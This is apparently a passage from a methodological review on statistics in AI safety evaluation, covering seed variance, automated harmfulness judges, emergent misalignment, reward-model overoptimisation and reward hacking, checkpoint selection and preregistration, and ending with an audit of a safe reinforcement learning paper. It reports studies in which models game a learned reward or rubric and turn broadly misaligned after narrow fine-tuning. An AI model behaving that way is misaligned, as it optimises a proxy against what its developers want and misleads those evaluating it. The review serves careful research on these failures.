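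For example, 440 prompts with B = 4, Q = 35 and W = 28 percentage points would fit a model that gives harmful responses about 28% of the time.

| Fine-tunings | Responses per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 5 | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Asking the same model again barely helps, just as extra test episodes barely help with a robot. When two methods are tested on the same prompts, most of the error from the choice of prompts cancels out of the difference between them, but the error from training does not.

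A test can therefore look stable when researchers repeat it without retraining the model. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, re-ran 60 of its 155 cases twice and found that the overall rate of successful attacks stayed about the same. In 27 of 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. The category result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because 60 cases across 30 categories average only two each. The experiment also measured only sampling variance, since it did not involve retraining.

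The formula assumes that the same prompts are difficult in every run, which may not be true. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a test of cause and effect, the runs averaged 73% accuracy, but two runs gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions. If safety training behaves similarly, two models with the same share of harmful responses could fail on quite different requests.

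### One fine-tuning, five seeds

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such choices matter. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and the study tested whether measurements of this effect are repeatable. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two general collections of instructions and answers. Each collection had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions.

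They trained every combination of model and data with five seeds for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The harmfulness score is the share of these requests that an automated judge classifies as fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every combination and with every seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. The largest difference was for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A paper that compared two defences with one run each could therefore report an advantage of 0.09 for one of them even if neither had any effect.

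This example from Fraser and colleagues uses a temperature of 0.7, so both training and sampling add variance to the scores. With 440 prompts and a score near 0.78, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the highest and lowest scores of five identical models would be at most about 4.6 points apart on average. The gap of 9 points is nearly twice that, but it is also the largest of many gaps in the study. They also tested single models five times each, and the scores usually varied more after fine-tuning than before.

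The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. The ranges for Llama overlapped so much across seeds that a researcher who ran only one seed could have reached the opposite conclusion.

A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference takes about ten fine-tunings per method, according to the usual sample-size formula. That is affordable for small models. Fraser and colleagues paid $17 to $38 for each fine-tuning of GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service.

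In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 questions. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Sampling 1,000 questions would imply an error of about 3.4 points either way, and they describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. The models always output the most likely word, so temperature did not contribute to the variation.

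This experiment measured ability, not safety, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The scores also look more like one failed run out of three than ordinary scatter. But the result changed how the researchers interpreted their weeks of work building five more training sets to improve the score, because every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the gap between seeds. Confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per version, which they could not afford.

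### When more seeds change the ranking

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows a safety ranking that reversed when more seeds were added. Immunisation prepares a published model so that later fine-tuning on harmful data has less effect. The study compares its own method, BECON, with an earlier method, RepNoise, by attacking the immunised models and measuring a harmful score, where lower is better. Its main results for models with published weights use one seed. It adds two seeds for two attacks in which RepNoise had scored better.

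| Attack | Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise looks much better than BECON on the first seed under both attacks, but worse on each of the other seeds. The averages still don't establish that BECON is better. Under the 20-epoch attack, they differ by 6.8 points, with a standard error of 8.6. There is clearer evidence that RepNoise gives far less predictable results, which matters to anyone who plans to immunise a model only once.

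The choice of which results to repeat also favours BECON. Extra seeds could overturn only the two comparisons BECON had lost, because those it had won kept their single seed. Repeating all the results, or a random selection of them, would avoid this.

More seeds can also confirm a result. *DACE* (2026) trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, and repeats its comparison with a rival method, MAGIC, on three seeds for one model. The main safety differences were ten to a hundred times larger than the spread between seeds. On two other measures, whether the model still answers harmless requests and how well it follows instructions, the paper concludes that the order of the two methods is noise. A single run can therefore be enough to detect a very large safety effect, but not to show whether the model became less helpful or worse at following instructions.

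Researchers have not settled how common single runs are in safety training. Fraser and colleagues write that such experiments usually run once because of the cost, but they give no count. The nearest count comes from a 2022 review of 85 papers on language processing in general. According to Zhou and colleagues, the review found risky uses of seeds in more than half of the papers and a single fixed seed in 24 (28%), but safety papers may differ. Studies that check several seeds tend to do so for only part of their results. In *DACE*, for example, two tables use three seeds, and the other detailed tables come from single runs.

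### Errors that more runs cannot average out

Testing more responses or repeating the fine-tuning more times won't remove a mistake that the judge makes consistently. Suppose 20% of model A's responses are harmful and 24% of model B's are. The judge catches 90% of A's harmful responses but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's are more polite. If the judge never mislabels a harmless response, the measured rate of harmful responses is 18% for A and 16.8% for B, so B looks safer even though it is more harmful.

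Consistency is a poor test for such errors. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score responses from 0 to 10 for how well they matched human values. When it scored the same responses again, 94% of the scores were identical. But its agreement with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on 100 responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

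A judge's instructions can reverse its verdict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a rubric, a list of criteria that earn points. Strong judges that used a rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without one preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, and the rubric evidently rewarded the added completeness more than it penalised the other changes.

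### How long to fine-tune

Earlier studies disagreed about whether fine-tuning a model for longer makes it more harmful. One found a small decrease between one epoch and five, and another found a general increase. In Fraser and colleagues' experiment, harmfulness either kept rising after the first epoch or stayed at its raised level in all four combinations of model and data. Results differed by up to 9 points between seeds, so a small decrease in a single run would be weak evidence against this pattern.

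Research on emergent misalignment follows training more closely. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 code examples, which took about 40 updates, and saved around eight checkpoints per run. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds each. They then sampled three responses to each of 240 prompts, and counted a model as misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one.

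Of the 12 models, two were misaligned on both seeds and three on just one. A study that used one seed per model could therefore have reported anywhere from two to five misaligned models, depending on the seeds. Two seeds are also too few to tell how often those three models would become misaligned.

For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one. On average, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by then. In five of the seven affected runs it had learned at least 90%, so stopping early would have avoided most of the damage with little loss of learning on the task.

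The last safe update varied between runs. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it was update 8 on both seeds, but for Qwen3-235B it was update 24 on one seed and update 12 on the other. Stopping the second Qwen run at update 24 because that was safe in the first would have meant training it for twice as long as was safe. Experimenters therefore need to test each new run to decide when to stop it.

The choice of checkpoint also depends on the size of the test, because "not significantly worse" is easier to satisfy with fewer responses. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 and responses are independent. With 720 responses per model, the rule rejects a checkpoint once the insecure version scores about 0.3 points worse. With 72 responses, it still accepts a gap of 0.9 points. A smaller test would make the same run look safe for longer. Requiring the whole confidence interval for the gap to stay within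 a preset tolerance, as for cost limits, would avoid this.

Early stopping works only if the model learns the task before it becomes misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, typically after learning about 39% of the task. No checkpoint that reached at least 90% of the final task performance was aligned. The choice of measure also affects when misalignment is detected. In the second Qwen3-235B run, answers on a test of truthfulness did not get significantly worse until after update 36, long after the broader misalignment had appeared.

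A short training budget can also make a defence look permanent when it only delays the problem. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricts certain internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. The defence held for the standard single epoch, but misalignment eventually returned with further training. The longer runs kept the learning rate constant, while the one-epoch runs lowered it to zero. Their first epochs are therefore not exactly comparable, but the result still shows that a defence can hold for one epoch and fail after several.

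The number of updates means little without the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment in most cases grew as the error on the training data fell. Two fine-tuning methods compared at the same epoch may therefore differ because one model has learned the task and the other has not. Reporting task performance next to the harmful share would show whether this had happened.

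### When the reward is a learned proxy

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This score is only a proxy for what people want. If training continues for long enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

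The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons instead. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, and could then train against a proxy and check the gold score during training.

They measured how far training had moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y from the trained model. Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and the starting model give to a response. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward in reinforcement learning followed

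R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The curve starts at zero, rises and then falls. At the peak its slope is zero:

R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0

This gives log d = α/β − 1, so the best distance is

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is β × d*. The second derivative is −β/d, which is negative, so this is a maximum. The curve returns to zero at exp(α/β), which is e × d*, or about 2.7 times the best distance. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

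The peak is sensitive to the constants because they appear in an exponent. With α = 1 and β = 0.40, the best d is 4.5 and the KL divergence there is 20. If β is 10% lower, they rise to 5.9 and 35. An experimenter who estimates the constants from a few early checkpoints could therefore stop far from the real peak.

### Why equal steps can give the wrong winner

Dividing the curve by its peak removes the constants, so if x = d/d*, the gold reward as a share of its maximum is x(1 − log x). Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates if nothing restrains it. This means d grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so the same curve describes reward over training time.

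Suppose method A peaks after 200 updates with a gold reward of 1.00, and method B peaks after 400 with 0.90.

| Updates | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

Method A does better than method B at 200 updates, but B does better at 400, when it is at its best and A is far past its peak. A would win if the experimenter could stop each method at its own best point. But B may be the better choice if nobody can measure the gold reward during training, because a badly chosen stopping time hurts it less.

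Comparing methods at the same KL divergence instead of the same number of updates does not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It improved and then overoptimised at much smaller divergences than reinforcement learning did, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare different kinds of optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping earlier, though they warn that this could depend on the settings.

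### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). It measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, overoptimisation can begin before the first epoch is complete. Comparing checkpoints only at the end of each epoch could therefore miss the peak in quality.

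A KL divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the Pythia model with a method that rewards varied responses instead of penalising distance from the starting model. At similar divergences, the model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimised, while those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion had not collapsed.

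The amount of preference data also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the possible improvement that is proportional to

√(min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further does not raise the bound and risks overoptimisation. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies increasing K by about 0.7.

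In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold reward varied with M closely as predicted. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a new one, so the rule still needs to be tested in actual RLHF. Even so, if a benchmark sets the same KL limit for every method, that limit could be too high for a method with little preference data.

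*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) collects new preferences and retrains the proxy reward model over several rounds. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but with diminishing returns. The budget for such methods includes both the number of rounds and the number of updates in each.

### Equal steps in practice

Real training curves from a story-writing experiment show the problem with using equal numbers of training steps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models on the preferences of automated judges and used a larger reference judge to rate the resulting stories. In one comparison, the judge that supplied the preferences was either an off-the-shelf reasoning model or the same model after it was trained to judge stories.

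After 460 updates, the language model that learned from the off-the-shelf judge had the higher Elo rating, 542 against 501. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that lead wins about 56% of pairwise comparisons. But the model that learned from the trained judge had earlier peaked at 803, above the other model's peak. If a paper reported only the last step, readers would conclude that training the judge had made the model slightly worse.

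The time of the peak also varied with the size of the language model, so no single stopping point is fair to all four models. With a trained reasoning judge of fixed size, the two smallest models peaked near the end of the recorded training, the 4-billion-parameter model at about update 320, and the 8-billion-parameter model at about update 130.

Raychev and colleagues mainly compared judges that reason before answering with judges that answer directly. Models trained by direct judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight settings, and averaging each run's five best checkpoints gave the same count. Those models also lost less between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 Elo points compared with 130. Reporting the last checkpoint instead of the peak would therefore add about 70 points to their average lead. The intervals leave out variation between training runs, and a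 check with a different judge was inconclusive, so the ranking may not apply beyond this reference judge.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a remedy for overoptimisation that ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on satisfying the same few criteria. They tracked quality with a stronger judge every 20 steps for 600 steps. Without the remedy, this judge's score for the larger model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

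The next table compares ordinary training with a remedy that ignores about 30% of the criteria. Each cell gives the stronger judge's score for ordinary training, then for the remedy.

| Model and subject | Best checkpoint | Mean of steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 31.2 / 30.9 | 28.2 / 29.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 67.5 / 69.4 | 50.4 / 56.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 27.9 / 28.0 | 23.2 / 23.9 |
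| 4 billion parameters, science | 63.2 / 62.6 | 41.6 / 47.0 |

At the best checkpoint the two versions are close, with ordinary training slightly ahead in two of the four rows. Late in training the remedy leads in all four. With only one run per version, the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the pattern fits Yang and colleagues' interpretation that the remedy mainly slows the decline after the peak.

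The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one used for training, which made it too expensive for scoring every response but affordable for a test every 20 steps. A developer who can afford those tests could stop ordinary training at its peak, and would then gain little from the remedy.

The effects of training length and seed can also be hard to separate when runs on different seeds stop at different steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward designs on three seeds, with runs ending at step 180 on one seed, 230 on another and 310 on the third. One design, which rewards partly correct answers and the right format, led on the two seeds with shorter runs. Another, without the format reward, reached the highest score on the third seed at step 310. The difference could come from the seed or from the extra training. Cutting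 all runs at step 180 makes the lengths equal, but on one seed the design without the format reward had a temporary collapse from step 130 to step 190. The study measured how well models answer questions, not safety.

### Choosing checkpoints with a small test

A rising training reward is not a safe guide to the best checkpoint. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. Developers therefore need to run a separate test at intervals, and they often keep it small to save time. But in one of Verma's evaluations, the ranking from 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

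Chance can easily produce such a reversal. Suppose one checkpoint has a true accuracy of 60% and another has 55%. If their errors are independent, the worse one will score higher about a third of the time on a test with 36 questions, and about 6% of the time on a test with 500.

Selecting among many checkpoints makes the error larger. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 55% and independent errors, the highest score among them averages about 68% on a test with 36 questions and 58% on one with 500.

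A small test is even less informative about rare harmful behaviour. If all 36 responses in a test are harmless, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as 8%, by the same bound as for episodes without violations. With 500 harmless responses, the upper limit is 0.6%.

Small tests can also make training methods look more different than they are. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compares several learning-rate schedules and measures the largest difference in alignment score between them. This difference shrank steadily as the number of evaluated responses grew, which suggests that much of the schedule's apparent effect was measurement noise.

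The choice of questions can also bias a small test. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the study that first described emergent misalignment got its best-known result, a misalignment rate of 20%, from eight questions selected after testing because they showed interesting behaviour. Emergent misalignment also appeared on 48 questions fixed in advance, but at a rate of only 6%.

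## Writing the protocol in advance and checking a published comparison

An experimenter who writes down every choice before training can't adjust them later to suit a favoured method. The protocol also lets readers separate the planned tests from ideas that came up afterwards.

### A protocol for two methods on four tasks

Suppose a researcher has developed method A and wants to know whether it earns more reward than an established method B when both respect the cost limit. A complete protocol could look like this:

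| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Point Goal, Point Push, Car Circle and Hopper Velocity from Safety-Gymnasium, each at the first level with a constraint |
| Cost limits | 10 and 25 on every task, with separate training for each |
| Training budget | 20 million steps per run for both methods |
| Checkpoints | Ten per run, one every 200,000 steps over the last 2 million |
| Final evaluation | 100 new episodes per checkpoint, with sampled actions and the same evaluation seeds for both methods |
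| Primary measures | Mean episodic cost and mean reward of each run, over all ten checkpoints |
| Secondary measures | Violation rate, cost rate, cumulative violation and the worst run |
| Training seeds | 20 per method, task and limit, none of them used in tuning |
| Tuning | Eight settings per method, five seeds on each task, at a limit of 25; one setting per method for all tasks |
| Safety verdict | Safe if the whole 95% seed-level interval for the cost is below the limit plus 2, unsafe if it is all above, otherwise undecided |
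| Comparison | If both methods are safe, a two-sided permutation test on reward; if only one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one wins; otherwise no winner |
| Failed runs | Repeat a run after a machine fault; give any other failed run the highest cost and lowest reward seen on that task |
| Release | Code, settings, seeds, training curves, checkpoints, and the cost and reward of every test episode |

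Whether a method counts as safe depends on both the tolerance and the number of seeds. With 20 runs, the interval extends 0.47 standard deviations to each side of the mean. A method whose measured cost is exactly at the limit counts as safe only if the standard deviation across its runs is below about 4.3. A method with more variable runs needs a lower measured cost.

The four tasks and two limits give up to eight reward tests. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on. With 20 runs per method, a single test at the 0.05 threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. At the strictest threshold, 0.05/8, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

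The treatment of failed runs can change a result by itself. *SafeExplorer* (2026) counts how often a robot falls during training before it reaches a set reward, which some runs never do. The researchers left those runs out of the average and marked them as failures, rather than treating them as if they had succeeded only at the end of the budget. They also printed the number of successful runs next to each average, without which a reader would see only how the successful runs went. On one running task, the new method succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and two comparison methods each succeeded in 5 of 10, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.65).

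The worst run belongs in the results because averages can hide it. On the quadrotor task that Yun and colleagues used, 70% of CPO's test episodes were safe. The interquartile mean over its ten runs was 83%, but the worst run had no safe episodes.

### Adding up the compute

| Part | Runs | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning: 2 methods × 8 settings × 4 tasks × 5 seeds | 320 | 6.4 billion |
| Final training: 2 methods × 4 tasks × 2 limits × 20 seeds | 320 | 6.4 billion |
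| Testing the final runs on 1,000 episodes each | | 0.32 billion |
| Testing the tuning runs on 100 episodes each | | 0.03 billion |
| Total | 640 | about 13.2 billion |

Tomilin and colleagues measured peak speeds of 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second for Safety-Gymnasium on their hardware. At those speeds, simulation alone would take 8 to 51 days on one machine. Judging by the runs in Spoor and colleagues' study, simulation and learning together would take about 8,600 core-hours. In CRAX, the same 640 runs at 500 million steps each would take about six days on one GPU if both methods trained as fast as PPO.

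If this is too much, dropping one of the two limits saves about a quarter of the steps and leaves the remaining comparisons as precise as before, whereas using fewer seeds would make all of them less precise.

Half of the compute goes into tuning because a large final experiment can't make up for badly chosen settings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings with three seeds on two randomly selected tasks and then evaluated them with 250 seeds. Only about 40% found the correct order of the algorithms. In the protocol above, each setting gets 20 tuning runs because one setting has to serve all four tasks. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) also separates tuning from evaluation, with 10 seeds for tuning and 30 for evaluation.

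### What to fix and what to explore

The researcher has to fix every row of the protocol before the final runs begin, but can use the tuning runs to choose the settings. If the cost in those runs is still drifting after 20 million steps, the researcher can lengthen the budget for both methods. If the spread between runs is much larger than expected, the researcher can add seeds. Neither change favours a method, provided that no tuning run counts towards the final result.

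After the final runs, researchers can explore the data however they like. They might try other windows, other measures, or a grid of reporting rules, or look for an explanation for one strange run. The paper should label these results as exploratory. If a surprising pattern matters, new runs with new seeds can test it.

Even a small, openly stated choice made after seeing the results can inflate a reported average. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of one step in their method and state that they report the better one for each task. If two versions are equally good, the better of their measured averages is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. With five runs per method, as in the paper, that is a quarter of the standard deviation between runs. A protocol could avoid this by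 choosing the version on tuning seeds.

Mistakes in the code are a special case because nobody can plan for them. The researcher should repeat all affected runs of both methods, publish the old results next to the new ones, and record whether anyone had seen the results before finding the mistake. Otherwise, researchers may search for mistakes only when their own method loses.

### Checklists, guides and preregistration

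Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, answer a checklist about their experiments. They state whether the paper specifies all the training and test details needed to understand the results, including how they chose the settings, and whether it reports error bars or other evidence of statistical significance. Under the guidelines reproduced in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers should state clearly whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, which source of variation it covers, and how they calculated it.

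The checklist is about disclosure and sets no minimum number of runs. *ToolSearcher* (2026) answers the question about error bars by explaining that they would have required too much compute, while *RL-IF* (2026) reports at least three seeds per experiment and standard errors. With three normally distributed results, an error bar extending one standard error on each side of the sample mean contains the true mean only 58% of the time, and one extending two standard errors contains it 82% of the time.

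Neither question mentions constraints. A safety paper can answer both fully and still omit the cost limit used to train each method, whether costs were measured during training or on a frozen policy, which checkpoint and window the results come from, and how many runs exceeded the limit. The request for "all the training and test details" could cover these points, but only if the researchers think to include them.

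The guide by Patterson and colleagues goes much further. It recommends tuning first and then running the chosen settings again. If the best setting lies at the edge of the tested range, the experimenter should widen the range. The workflow also has the experimenter decide whether more runs are needed. An experimenter who decides this after seeing a p-value needs a corrected threshold.

Although the guide measures performance by reward, some of its tools suit costs even better. A tolerance interval gives a range that contains a stated share of runs at a stated confidence, whereas a confidence interval only estimates where the mean lies. For costs, the upper end of the range matters most. With confidence 1 − q^n, the highest cost among n runs is at least as high as the costs of a share q of future runs. With 20 runs and 95% confidence, q is 86%. Covering 90% of future runs at the same confidence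 takes 29 runs.

Patterson and colleagues also warn about episode cutoffs, which return a stuck agent to the start. On a task where a car must climb a hill, a short cutoff made one algorithm look much better and more consistent. In a safety benchmark, a short cutoff could end an episode before a stuck robot has built up much cost, so the episode length belongs in the protocol too.

*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and environment, and recommends experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves. The protocol above has a narrower aim, since it compares two methods and can end without a winner, but it would still miss small differences.

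Preregistration, which is common in clinical trials, means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a benchmark, a public copy of the protocol and code would be enough. But simulations are easy to run in secret, so a researcher could see the results first and register the plan afterwards. One remedy is deriving the final training seeds from a random number published only after registration. The researcher could not then have seen the final runs before registering, although private runs with other seeds might still have shaped the plan.

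It is hard to tell how often papers follow such practices. Mathieu and colleagues counted the runs per method in 18 papers, but counts of papers that state a checkpoint rule or a smoothing window are harder to find.

### An audit of SB-TRPO

*SB-TRPO*, by Wagner and colleagues, is a good paper to check because it documents its experiments in unusual detail. The method is for tasks where any cost is unacceptable. At each update, it estimates the largest cost reduction that a small policy change could achieve, requires a fixed share β of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. The main results compare it with ten other methods on seven tasks.

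| Choice | What the paper discloses | What it could favour | What a reader can recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | 20 million steps for every method | Fast learners | Longer runs, using the published commands |
| Checkpoint | End of training, with no selection | Methods whose cost happens to be low at the end | Values at other points, from the training curves |
| Reported value | Last 50 training episodes | Methods that explore little | Costs of the frozen policies, after retraining |
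| Curves | Average over 20 epochs | Methods whose cost swings | Unsmoothed curves, after retraining |
| Seeds | Five per method | Lucky methods | Results with more seeds |
| Settings | Full table; a search over β, library defaults for the rivals | SB-TRPO | Results with tuned rivals |
| Cost limit | Zero for all rivals; 15 in an extra test of four | SB-TRPO on the harder tasks | The change in each rival's results, from two tables |

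The training budget probably didn't favor SB-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues report that SB-TRPO can keep improving with longer training while the other methods level off, and a 125% longer run on a button-pressing task supports the claim about SB-TRPO. Training every method for the same number of steps also gave the others far more computation, because their policy updates took between 13 and 340 times as long as SB-TRPO's.

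The reported values fit the paper's aim less well. Wagner and colleagues are interested in the policy people would deploy and assume that violations during training do no harm, but the costs they report come from training episodes. With 1,000-step episodes, the last 50 episodes cover two and a half epochs, while each point on the smoothed curves covers 400 episodes. Testing the frozen policies after training would match the aim better.

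The researchers did not tune all the methods equally. They searched over values of β between 0.6 and 0.9 and used 0.75 on every task, but apart from the limit, they left the competing methods at the SafePO library's defaults. Those include the multiplier's starting value of 0.001, which matters a great deal under a zero limit. The table of settings also lists 50 iterations for calculating each SB-TRPO update direction, compared with 15 for CPO and TRPO with a multiplier. However, the results don't depend on β = 0.75. Other values gave a nearly linear trade-off between reward and safety, and the competing methods shown alongside mostly did worse.

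The zero limit is well justified, since a positive limit explicitly permits unsafe events. For a rival method, however, the limit also controls the trade-off between safety and reward, much as β does for SB-TRPO. The extra test with a limit of 15 shows how much the limit matters, and the next table gives the results on Point Goal. Safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

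| Method | Safe reward, limit 0 | Safe episodes, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 | Safe episodes, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.09 | 79% | −0.18 | 82% |
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% | 0.29 | 69% |
| RCPO | −0.01 | 85% | 1.0 | 71% |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 88% | 1.2 | 66% |

SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.6, with 68% safe episodes. Its safe reward was 3.8 higher than C-TRPO's when C-TRPO trained with a limit of zero, but only 0.4 higher when C-TRPO trained with a limit of 15 and was nearly as safe. If the printed spreads of 0.5 are standard deviations over five runs, a difference of 0.4 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.24). SB-TRPO's safety advantage over the rivals trained with relaxed limits is much clearer on two other tasks. On Car Circle, 99% of its episodes were safe, compared with 44% to 69% for the four rivals. On Swimmer Velocity, 98% of its episodes were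 safe, and none of the rivals had more than 1%.

The paper describes the spreads as standard deviations across seeds, but some of the cost spreads are too large for that. Costs are never negative, so the standard deviation of n values can be at most √n times their mean, which happens when all but one of them are zero. For five runs, the maximum is 2.24 times the mean. CPO's cost on Car Circle is 0.98 ± 6.63, a ratio of 6.8, and SB-TRPO's cost on Swimmer Velocity is 0.87 ± 3.24, a ratio of 3.7. The spreads may include variation between epochs or episodes. In one case the ratio is 10, which is what 100 values would give if only one were non-zero, and five runs of 20 epochs would provide 100 values. The spreads seem to be mislabelled, which doesn't obviously favour any method but prevents readers from calculating seed-level intervals.

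The main claim also depends on how the paper defines "best". SB-TRPO counts as best on a task if it has the highest safe reward among methods with at least 50% safe episodes, or the highest share of safe episodes among methods with a positive safe reward. It meets this standard on all seven tasks, with ties on two, but it leads on both measures only on Point Push. On Point Goal, FOCOPS had a higher safe reward (2.2), but the 50% cutoff excludes it because only 34% of its episodes were safe. A cutoff is reasonable when the goal is zero cost, and the table lists both measures, so readers can apply a different cutoff.

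Wagner and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing nearly everything needed for this audit. They define their measures by formula, list the settings for all methods, and give the exact commands. They also acknowledge that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and they recommend extra safeguards in deployment.

Repeating the main comparison would take 385 runs and 7.7 billion steps. A smaller test would resolve more of the doubt. It would run SB-TRPO, RCPO and C-TRPO on Point Goal with 20 new seeds each, using a limit of 15 for RCPO and C-TRPO. This would take 60 runs and 1.2 billion steps, or between 17 hours and 5 days of simulation at the speeds measured for Safety-Gymnasium.

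### Signs of a fragile result

A reader without the time for a full audit can look for a few warning signs:

- The cost curve stops at a trough. If its last two peaks are above the limit, the method may have passed only because training ended at a good moment.
- The budgets are unequal. Multiplying epochs by steps per epoch for each method will reveal this. Different lengths do less damage if they are balanced, as in one experiment by Tetteh and Fleming, where three runs of each method lasted 1 million steps and three lasted 2 million.
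- The paper doesn't explain its window, or the table and the end of the curve disagree. The reported value may then come from a favourable stretch of training.
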